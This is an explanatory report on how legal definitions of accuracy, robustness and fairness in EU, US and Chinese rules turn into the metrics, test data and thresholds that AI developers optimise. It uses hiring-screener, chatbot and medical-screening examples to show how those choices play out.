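# How differing legal definitions of accuracy, robustness and fairness shape what AI developers optimize

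## How a legal definition becomes a target for developers

Lawmakers and standards bodies in the European Union, the United States and China ask developers to make AI systems accurate, robust and fair. These words have no fixed technical meaning. A "fair" hiring tool might select men and women at the same rate, or it might make mistakes about them equally often, and a tool can do one without the other. To build or test a system to meet these requirements, developers need a quantity to measure, data to compute it on, and a value it has to reach. Officials, standards committees and developers each decide some of these details, and their choices affect which properties of a system developers try to improve.

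Broadly, a robust system keeps its performance stable when conditions change, but developers can interpret that in very different ways. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team, working on kidney cancer in slides of stained tissue, tested its classifier with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. It used six methods of attack at three strengths each. The other team, looking for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained its model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. This tested the model under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Both teams reported the same statistic before and after the change, the probability that the model scores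 a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Each team could fairly call its result a measure of robustness, but a hospital could not use either result to predict how that classifier would perform on the other team's test.

### Laws, frameworks, standards and certificates

The documents that use these words differ in legal force, and laws such as the EU's AI Act are binding. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The requirement applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The legal text, on the European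 Commission's *Article 15* page, specifies no number or metric.

The best-known voluntary framework for AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated at the start. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment.

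The EU regulation on standardisation, published on EUR-Lex, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, since a regulator who doubts the product has to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page. A provider may ignore the standard, but then has to show compliance some other way.

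The *Conformity assessment* page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a certificate as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. How much a certificate proves depends on which requirements the certifier checked. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, but its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The European Commission has therefore asked for a separate standard, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must still meet the Act's quality management requirement.

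### From legal text to threshold

In the EU, the legal text is meant to be translated into a harmonised standard, then a metric, then a threshold. For accuracy, the choice of metric and threshold is mostly left to the provider. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. They doubt that it will settle which errors matter most or how many are tolerable.

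One example is an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If two in every thousand moles are melanomas, a program that always answers "benign" is right 99.8% of the time and misses every cancer. Someone has to choose a better metric, decide how to weigh it against others, pick test data that resemble the patients, and decide what level of performance is good enough. That level depends on how the system is used. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up arguably has to outperform the dermatologist, while one that helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer may not have to.

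The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment without defining it statistically. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines on employee selection, which are still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Pymetrics, a startup that scores job applicants on how they play a set of games, built this threshold into its software by requiring the lowest group's pass rate to be at least 0.8 times the highest group's. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) checked the source code and found that it implemented this requirement.

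Developers came to treat the four-fifths threshold as more authoritative than the agencies intended. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for their own enforcement. Courts decide for themselves whether there is disparate impact, the US term for a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, so an employer can lose with a ratio above four-fifths or win with one below it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reprints the guideline's full paragraph, in which the sentence after the threshold allows smaller differences to count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant. Engineers often leave that sentence out. A recent paper on hiring software, *Counterfactual,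 Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), introduces the four-fifths rule as the "dominant legal test" and gives the formula.

### The confusion matrix and three measures of fairness

Most measures of accuracy and fairness for yes-or-no decisions are calculated from the confusion matrix, a small table that groups people by the decision made about them and by what was actually true of them. Here are invented figures for 100 applicants from one group.

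| | Truly qualified (Y = 1) | Not qualified (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (D = 1) | 30 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Rejected (D = 0) | 20 false negatives | 40 true negatives |

The tool selected 40 of the 100 people, a selection rate of 40%. It selected 30 of the 50 qualified people, a true-positive rate of 60%, and 10 of the 50 unqualified people, a false-positive rate of 20%. Of the 40 people it selected, 30 were qualified, a positive predictive value of 75%. It was right about 70 of the 100 people, an accuracy of 70%. Measures of group fairness compare one or more of these rates between groups. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, and P(X | Y) is the probability of X among people for whom Y is true.

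The selection-rate ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group:

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid A=a)}{\max_g P(D=1 \mid A=g)}$$

In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or about 0.74, which is below four-fifths.

Equalised odds is the condition that true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group:

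$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

Predictive parity is the condition that those selected are equally likely to be truly qualified in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=b)$$

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) recounts a dispute in which each side used a different one of the last two formulas to judge COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to assess the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared false-positive rates and found that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had misclassified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as others. The developer, Northpointe, compared positive predictive values in the same records and found that about the same proportion of defendants with high-risk scores were re-arrested, whatever their race.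 No tool can equalise both measures across groups unless the groups have equal re-arrest rates or the predictions are perfect.

The three measures also need different data. A selection-rate ratio requires only the decisions and each person's group. Equalised odds requires the true outcome for everyone, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. Predictive parity requires outcomes only for the people selected, though someone still has to judge their work. The selection-rate ratio is therefore the easiest of the three to compute, and it is also the one with an official number attached, at least in American hiring.

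### Where a threshold acts

A developer can apply a number such as 0.8 at several points in the work, the deepest being the training objective. An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the training data. With a fairness constraint, it searches for the most accurate model among those whose selection-rate ratio is at least 0.8. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) gives a general method for turning definitions of fairness into sets of constraints on the model. Equalised odds needs one constraint for each combination of group and true outcome, so two groups require four. Raghavan and Kim see a drawback in automating the search, because the developer may have little idea which alternative models the algorithm passed over. They also report that many of these methods use an applicant's demographic characteristics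 as an input. Developers of hiring tools mostly avoid this because they fear that a court would treat it as discrimination in itself.

pymetrics applied its threshold later, in the choice between candidate models. It trained on game data from 50 to 100 of a client's strong performers and a comparison sample, with no demographic information in either. It then looked for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias, and measured bias on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity. The same number served again as a release test, which a model must pass before the provider puts it into service. Because pass rates depend on where the cut-off falls, pymetrics tested final models at two cut-offs, the 50th and the 70th percentile of scores. If no model passed, it deployed none.

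Developers can also apply a threshold after the model, in an output filter. Tamponi and colleagues mention a child-safety filter for videos, where blocking some acceptable videos is better than letting a harmful one through. Moving the filter's limit changes what children see without changing the underlying model. A cut-off score in hiring can work similarly. Raghavan and Kim warn that a developer might choose the cut-off at which selection rates are closest, even though the underlying ranking still favours one group.

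The last step is documentation, which makes the number a public commitment. Article 15 obliges providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that providers must also use the Act's technical documentation to justify their metrics and report accuracy for specific groups of people.

Outsiders can observe only some of this. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) receives the instructions for use. Anyone with access to a product can send test inputs through a filter, and anyone with the records can count the people a tool selected. Mitchell and colleagues note that disparities in decisions tend to be more visible to the public than disparities in error rates, because the true outcomes are often missing. But the training objective, the rejected candidate models and the results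 of a release test normally stay inside the company.

Wilson and colleagues could examine how pymetrics tests its models for bias because a contract gave them the source code and eight of the working notebooks in which the company's data scientists build models. They could not get a biased model past the test without the code flagging it. But nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading the model anyway. To prevent that, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist who reviewed the answers. Nobody could have learned this from the tool's decisions. The audit has limits, since pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university, some pymetrics employees are co-authors, and the auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as the target.

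### Strictest, weakest or most measurable

A provider that sells in several jurisdictions has to decide which definitions to build for. The strictest outcome is a product that meets the most demanding rule everywhere, even where the law would accept less. Good evidence that a European rule had this effect would be that American buyers receive the same model and accuracy declaration as German buyers, and that both date from the rule. The timing matters because a provider may sell a single version to save money, and that version may have met the rule before it was written.

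In the weakest outcome, the product meets a demanding rule only where the law forces it to. Signs of this would include separate regional versions or a filter that runs in one country but not another. Keeping a product out of a strict market probably belongs here too, because no user anywhere gets the benefit the rule was meant to provide.

The most measurable outcome is that developers focus on whichever requirement has a number or a ready test. Raghavan and Kim describe how a developer of hiring software can run a set of selection-rate tests, remove the data attributes that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Comparing requirements within a single regime could show whether the number is drawing effort away from other duties. For example, a provider might compute the ratio for every build but rarely check whether the score predicts job performance. Results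 that cluster just above 0.8 would be another hint. Most of this evidence is in internal records, so this outcome is harder to establish than the existence of a regional version. pymetrics also required a minimum level of predictive performance from its models, though that requirement is numerical too.

A provider can't take both the strictest and the weakest approach to the same rule, because the two differ in where the provider applies it. The provider can concentrate on the measurable parts of the rule under either approach. For example, one provider might run the 0.8 test on every model it sells worldwide and another only on models for American clients, with neither checking what the scores predict.

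A provider cannot always follow the strictest rule, because some rules cannot be ranked by strictness. A required ratio of 0.9 is stricter than one of 0.8, but an adversarial test is neither stricter nor laxer than a test on another country's X-rays. Equalised odds and predictive parity cannot be ranked either. A provider subject to both rules in such a pair cannot assume that meeting one will satisfy the other.

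## Finding out which definitions bind a product

Before a provider can decide which definitions to build for, it has to know which rules apply to its product and what happens if it breaks them. This section uses two invented products as examples, both offered in the EU, the United States and mainland China. The hiring screener, which its provider sells to employers, scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. The general chatbot answers questions from the public and runs on a large language model that its provider also built. These are the main rules that might apply to them, as of early December 2026.

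| Rule | Legal force | Who tests | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | The provider, plus an outside body for some products | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | The provider; the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluations | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
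| EU AI Act, ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | Binding | The provider | Since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| US Civil Rights Act, employment | Binding | The employer; agencies and courts after a complaint | Now | Back pay and court orders; damages if the discrimination was intentional |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Whoever adopts it | Any time | None |
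| Chinese filing of public generative AI services, using GB/T 45654-2025 | Filing is compulsory; the standard is formally only recommended | The provider or an evaluator it hires; officials review the result | Before public launch | Suspension of the service, besides penalties under other laws |

For large companies, the higher of the two figures is the limit on an EU fine.

### European duties and their start dates

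Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began to enforce it, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The high-risk duties for hiring tools had been due to start the same day, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them by 16 months. For high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act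 relies on.

A screener that is already on sale by December 2027 may have even longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly. Providers retrain hiring models often, so when the duties begin will depend largely on whether authorities count retraining as a significant design change. The postponement does not affect European laws on equal treatment and data protection, which already apply to employers that use the screener.

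The provider does most of the testing. Article 43 lets the provider of a hiring tool assess the tool's conformity without an outside body. For AI in a regulated product, the safety law for that product determines whether an outside body takes part. Some of these laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of using an outside body, and the Digital Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI to the product does not automatically remove that option.

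The chatbot's model is covered by a separate chapter of the Act, which deals with general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document these models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also run adversarial tests and reduce the risks it finds. Article 15, which sets accuracy and robustness requirements, applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is a high-risk system.

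General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and the European Parliament reports that the European Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice. It describes such codes as voluntary tools that resemble harmonised standards but do not give a presumption of conformity.

If the chatbot can make images, it also comes under a ban, added by the Digital Omnibus, that covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. It also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards in place. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they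 match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. This is in effect a robustness requirement, but the preamble sets no pass rate.

### How a European standard acquires legal effect

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its members are experts from industry, universities and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. The Commission says its officials attend meetings to keep the drafts in line with the Act but do not write the text.

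A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national members comment and vote. To pass, it needs support from enough countries, representing enough of the population. A formal vote normally follows before publication. The Commission then reviews the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. An annex maps the Act's requirements to clauses of the standard, so a provider can check which requirements the presumption does not cover.

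In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that followed in October 2025. The two bodies asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, so that the standards could be available by the end of 2026. They also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could skip the formal vote, with comments from the enquiry left for the next version of the standard. This saves time, but if a national member objects to how a draft measures robustness, for example, providers might have to use the disputed method until the revision appears.

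Outsiders can see little of the drafting. All the committee's ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency around how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

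### Where the standards stand

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole process so far. It failed its first enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026, because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. National members and others sent 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

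BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers the procedures a provider must have for managing its systems. The screener's provider can follow EN 18286 and gain a presumption that those procedures comply, but not that the screener is accurate enough.

The standards on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. In February 2026 a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both, and its working group was about to send it to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and showed no part of the series on accuracy or robustness. DIN, the German standards body, now lists them as separate new projects, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives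 4 August 2026 as the start date for prEN 18229-4, and DIN gives the same date for prEN 18229-5. DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, next to a summary about transparency, so the renumbering is easy to miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mean the earlier joint draft when they discuss what prEN 18229-2 will require for accuracy.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, from either the data or the algorithm's design. In February, ETUC reported that the committee aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before the enquiry. It was still a draft in July, and in late October the European Parliament described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

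| Document | Subject | Latest known status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, applicable from 14 October 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | New project, August 2026 | Not yet |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project, August 2026 | Not yet |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, October 2026 | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI inside an organisation | Published 2023; proposed for European adoption in 2026 | Not intended |

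The last row could confuse buyers, because a European standard is not necessarily a harmonised one. CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry until 12 February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard, but ETUC states that nobody intends to harmonise it under the AI Act.

The accuracy and robustness standards may not be ready when the duties begin. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the close of its enquiry to its legal effect. At that pace, a standard would have to finish its enquiry by mid-March 2027 to take effect by 2 December, when the duties begin for the screener's provider. A draft that passed the first time could move faster, but these two projects began only in August 2026. The provider would be unwise to wait. It can draw on international standards, including the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness, but it would itself have to show that its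 choices satisfy Article 15.

### American law and the NIST framework

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination already applies to employers that use the screener. No authority has to approve the tool before it goes on sale, and outside scrutiny usually comes when an applicant or a federal agency challenges the results. An employer that loses a disparate-impact case may have to pay lost wages and change its selection procedure. Courts can award compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Since an executive order of April 2025, federal agencies have given disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

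Employers are usually the defendants, so providers tend to face legal requirements through their clients' demands. That may be changing. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells screening software, was itself liable as an agent of the employers that used the software.

The voluntary NIST framework has no such force. Nobody checks whether a company that claims to follow it does so, unless the company has promised a client that it will or wants to rely on its compliance in a legal dispute. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

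NIST is also revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to climate change, and to diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 the framework's web page still listed the revision as in progress, so the 2023 text remained the one to work from. A provider that cites the framework in a contract should name the version, because the revision could alter the passages on fairness even if American discrimination law stays the same.

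### How a recommended Chinese standard binds in practice

Chinese national standards labelled "GB" are mandatory, while those labelled "GB/T" are recommended. GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services, is therefore formally optional. Its practical force comes from a separate regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require providers of public-facing services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees the filings.

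The standard gives officials a basis for judging whether an assessment is good enough. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes its introduction and scope. The standard mainly covers the same class of services as the filing rule and is intended to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation. It also serves as a reference for oversight departments and outside evaluators, and an appendix sets out methods for assessing a service. A provider that ignored the standard would have to convince officials with other evidence. In practice, a provider can't open its chatbot to the Chinese public until the filing goes through, so a delay may cost it more than a fine would.

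The Interim Measures leave most penalties to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. That doubt probably applies more to what providers do after launch than to the filing, when officials have an assessment to review.

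### What this means for the screener and the chatbot

In December 2026 the screener's main legal risk among these rules comes from American discrimination law. Article 15 will not apply to it for another year, and there is no standard yet for measuring its accuracy or robustness. A provider with a limited testing budget has good reason to start with selection rates, because its American clients can already be sued over them and there is an official number to compare them with. The Chinese standard is unlikely to apply, because a tool that scores applications for employers is not a public generative AI service, though China's law on personal information covers automated decisions about people.

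China has the most demanding test for the chatbot before launch. In the EU, the provider already has duties for the underlying model and must tell users they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not have to declare an accuracy level. In the United States, the provider can choose whether to follow NIST's guidance, though some states have their own laws.

Who supervises a product in the EU depends partly on who built the model inside it. With some exceptions, the AI Office has sole responsibility when the same company or corporate group provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, as with the chatbot. If the screener's provider licensed a model from an unrelated company, a national authority would supervise the screener. Employers that use either product normally answer to national authorities, unless they belong to the provider's group.

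The chatbot's legal position can also change without any change to its code. For example, a German employer might start using it to rank job applicants after December 2027. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The employer would then have to show that the chatbot ranks applicants accurately and robustly enough, even though the company that built it may never have tested it for hiring.

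## Accuracy: choosing the measure and declaring the level

In machine learning, accuracy normally means the share of predictions that are correct. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification numbered TS 4213, gives the formula in terms of true and false positives and negatives:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

The AI Act, NIST and the Chinese standard for chatbots all use the word "accuracy" more broadly, and none of them sets a minimum value for it.

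### Four meanings of accuracy

The "appropriate" level of accuracy in Article 15 of the EU AI Act depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, according to Recital 74 in the Act's preamble. The system must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

In early 2022 ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, objected that the draft Act relied on accuracy metrics, which can make a cancer test look good even if it misses many cancers. The Commission later addressed this objection in its request for standards. The computer scientist Davenport quotes the passage in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. The passage defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Statistical accuracy is only one possible way to measure that.

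Under this definition, whether an output is accurate depends heavily on how the provider describes the task. Suppose a provider says its hiring screener predicts which applicants a recruiter would invite to interview. The screener is then accurate whenever it agrees with the recruiter, even if the recruiter misjudged the applicant. If the stated task is instead to predict who would do the job well, the same recommendation could be an error.

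Recital 74 urges providers to make the accuracy declaration in the instructions for use clear and free of misleading statements. The instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected level. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026, it was unclear whether anyone was developing them. The planned European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, probably won't supply a number for melanoma or hiring either, since StandICT.eu, a site that tracks standards, describes it as not sector-specific.

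NIST, borrowing from another international specification, defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". Accepted values are useful when nobody can observe the truth directly. A biopsy can show whether a mole was malignant, but the accepted value for a new employee's performance may just be a supervisor's rating. NIST advises developers to consider false-positive and false-negative rates, how well people work with the system, and whether the results hold outside the training conditions. It says they should always report accuracy together with a clearly defined, realistic test set. They "may" also break down the results by data segment, which the AI Act's documentation rules require for relevant groups of people.

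China's GB/T 45654-2025 has a clause on the accuracy of generated content, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Providers must take technical measures to make answers fit the user's intent better, contain fewer errors, and conform more closely to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". "Mainstream perception" differs from NIST's true values because a popular mistake could satisfy it. It also differs from the "truth-seeking" that US federal agencies are supposed to look for in the models they buy. The clause requires providers to improve accuracy but sets no level to reach. Assessors check compliance by reading the provider's documents, whereas they test output safety against a 90% pass rate.

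The standard is stricter in two places. Providers must have people check a sample from every batch of labelled data that teaches the model to do its tasks, and relabel any batch with inaccurate content. For chatbots in sensitive services such as medical or financial information, gross inaccuracy is also a content risk that counts against the pass rate. This may have little effect on the result, because the test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions but only 20 have to target this risk. With a bank that just meets both minimums, a chatbot that got all 20 badly wrong would lose about one percentage point.

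The international standards bodies ISO and IEC instead list measures for each type of task. TS 4213 covers classification, or sorting items into categories. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, also covers predicting quantities, grouping similar items and making recommendations. DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) gives the contents list of a draft standard for language systems, ISO/IEC 23282. For ranking, the draft includes precision among the top K results, which would suit a screener that produces a shortlist. For generated text, it includes BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. It also covers human ratings.

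A text can overlap heavily with a reference text and still be inaccurate in the Chinese sense. Suppose the reference is "The drug is not safe for pregnant women" and a chatbot writes "The drug is safe for pregnant women". Every word of the answer appears in the reference, in the same order, but the advice is dangerously wrong.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists the qualities of a good AI system and calls the nearest equivalent of accuracy "functional correctness". arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software quality site, explains that the standard had to change the usual definition of this term because machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. A payroll program that sometimes miscalculates tax has a bug, but some errors are normal for a classifier, and the provider has to decide how many are acceptable.

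### Screening 10,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a disease. An "all-clear" model flags nobody, while a "detector" model flags 1,160 people, including 180 of the 200 who are ill. In the table, recall is the true-positive rate, precision is the positive predictive value, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

| | All-clear model | Detector |
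|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged (TP) | 0 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged (FP) | 0 | 980 |
| Ill people missed (FN) | 200 | 20 |
| Healthy people cleared (TN) | 9,800 | 8,820 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | Undefined | About 16% |
| F1 score | 0% | About 26% |

The all-clear model scores eight percentage points higher on the statistical formula, although it is useless. A useless model can score higher even when the alternative is excellent. Davenport imagines a cancer that affects 1% of people and a test that catches every case but gives false alarms for 2% of healthy people. The test's error rate is 1.98%, while a test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong only 1% of the time. ISO/IEC TS 4213 warns that reporting accuracy alone can be inappropriate for this reason. The detector scores higher on the specification's other measures, such as recall and F1,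 but the specification leaves the choice among them to the user.

The all-clear model also seems more accurate under NIST's definition alone, because its results are wrong for 200 people, compared with 1,000 for the detector. But in its advice on measurement, NIST tells developers to take into account that some failures do more harm than others, which favours the detector because the all-clear model has a false-negative rate of 100%.

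Under Article 15 the all-clear model should fail, because it can't find ill people. Whether the detector passes depends on what happens to the people it flags, about five in six of whom are healthy. That error rate might be acceptable if they then have a cheap blood test, but not if they go straight to surgery.

The Chinese standard would not apply to a model inside a clinic, but it could apply to a public chatbot that answers the same question. Because the disease is rare, a chatbot that reassured everyone would be right 98% of the time, and its answers would mostly agree with common medical knowledge. But they would be a poor response to someone asking about their own symptoms. An assessor who only reviewed the provider's accuracy measures on paper might not notice the problem. A test question with textbook symptoms would have the best chance of catching it, because false reassurance there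 might count as gross inaccuracy.

### Four choices behind a declared figure

As the melanoma app example showed, a provider has to select metrics, balance them, measure them on test data and set a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each choice involves a value judgement about which errors are tolerable.

Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. One way to correct this is to give one kind of error more weight, for example by counting each missed illness as U false alarms. In the screening example, the all-clear model then has a total penalty of 200U and the detector has 980 + 20U, so the detector is better if U is more than about 5.4. Most people would probably set U far higher for a fatal disease, but the paper points out that even using such a factor is ethically controversial, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against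 the efficiency of a health service.

A provider that reports several metrics may want to combine them into one score. The F1 score does this for precision and recall, but it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model that flagged only 34 people in the clinic, 31 of them correctly, would have almost the same F1 score as the detector, even though it would miss 169 of the 200 ill people. A variant of the score has a parameter that lets the developer favour precision or recall, but the parameter's effect isn't linear, so an outsider would struggle to work out the developer's priorities from it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report each metric separately, which means the provider has to decide on a threshold for each one.

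The choice of test data can change a result as much as the choice of metric. The detector correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, so its accuracy is 90% however common the disease is, but its precision changes with the share of ill people. If half the people in the test set are ill, 90% of those it flags are ill, so a provider could truthfully report a precision of 90% for a model that achieves 16% in the clinic. NIST's request for realistic test sets is therefore important, and the provider's instructions for use should arguably mention the share of ill people as a circumstance that affects performance.

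An overall figure can also hide poor performance for some patients. Melanoma can look different in different populations. Suppose 160 of the 200 ill people have light skin and 40 have dark skin. If the model finds 152 of those with light skin and 28 of those with dark skin, its recall is 90% overall, but 95% for light skin and only 70% for dark skin.

Developers often try to make their test data representative by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the training and test sets. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. With less data, the developer may match each characteristic separately and still end up with too few Black women to measure how well the model works for them. Small numbers also make results uncertain, and a declaration that gives only a single figure doesn't show this. If a group includes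 20 ill people and the model finds 18, its recall is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

Test data can also make a model's performance look better than it is in less obvious ways. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that when a dataset has several images of each patient, splitting it by patient may give a better idea of performance on new patients. ISO/IEC TS 4213 has a similar example with recordings of native and non-native Spanish speakers. If the same person's voice is in both the training and test sets, the model can get the answer right by recognising the speaker, and it may then do much worse with new speakers.

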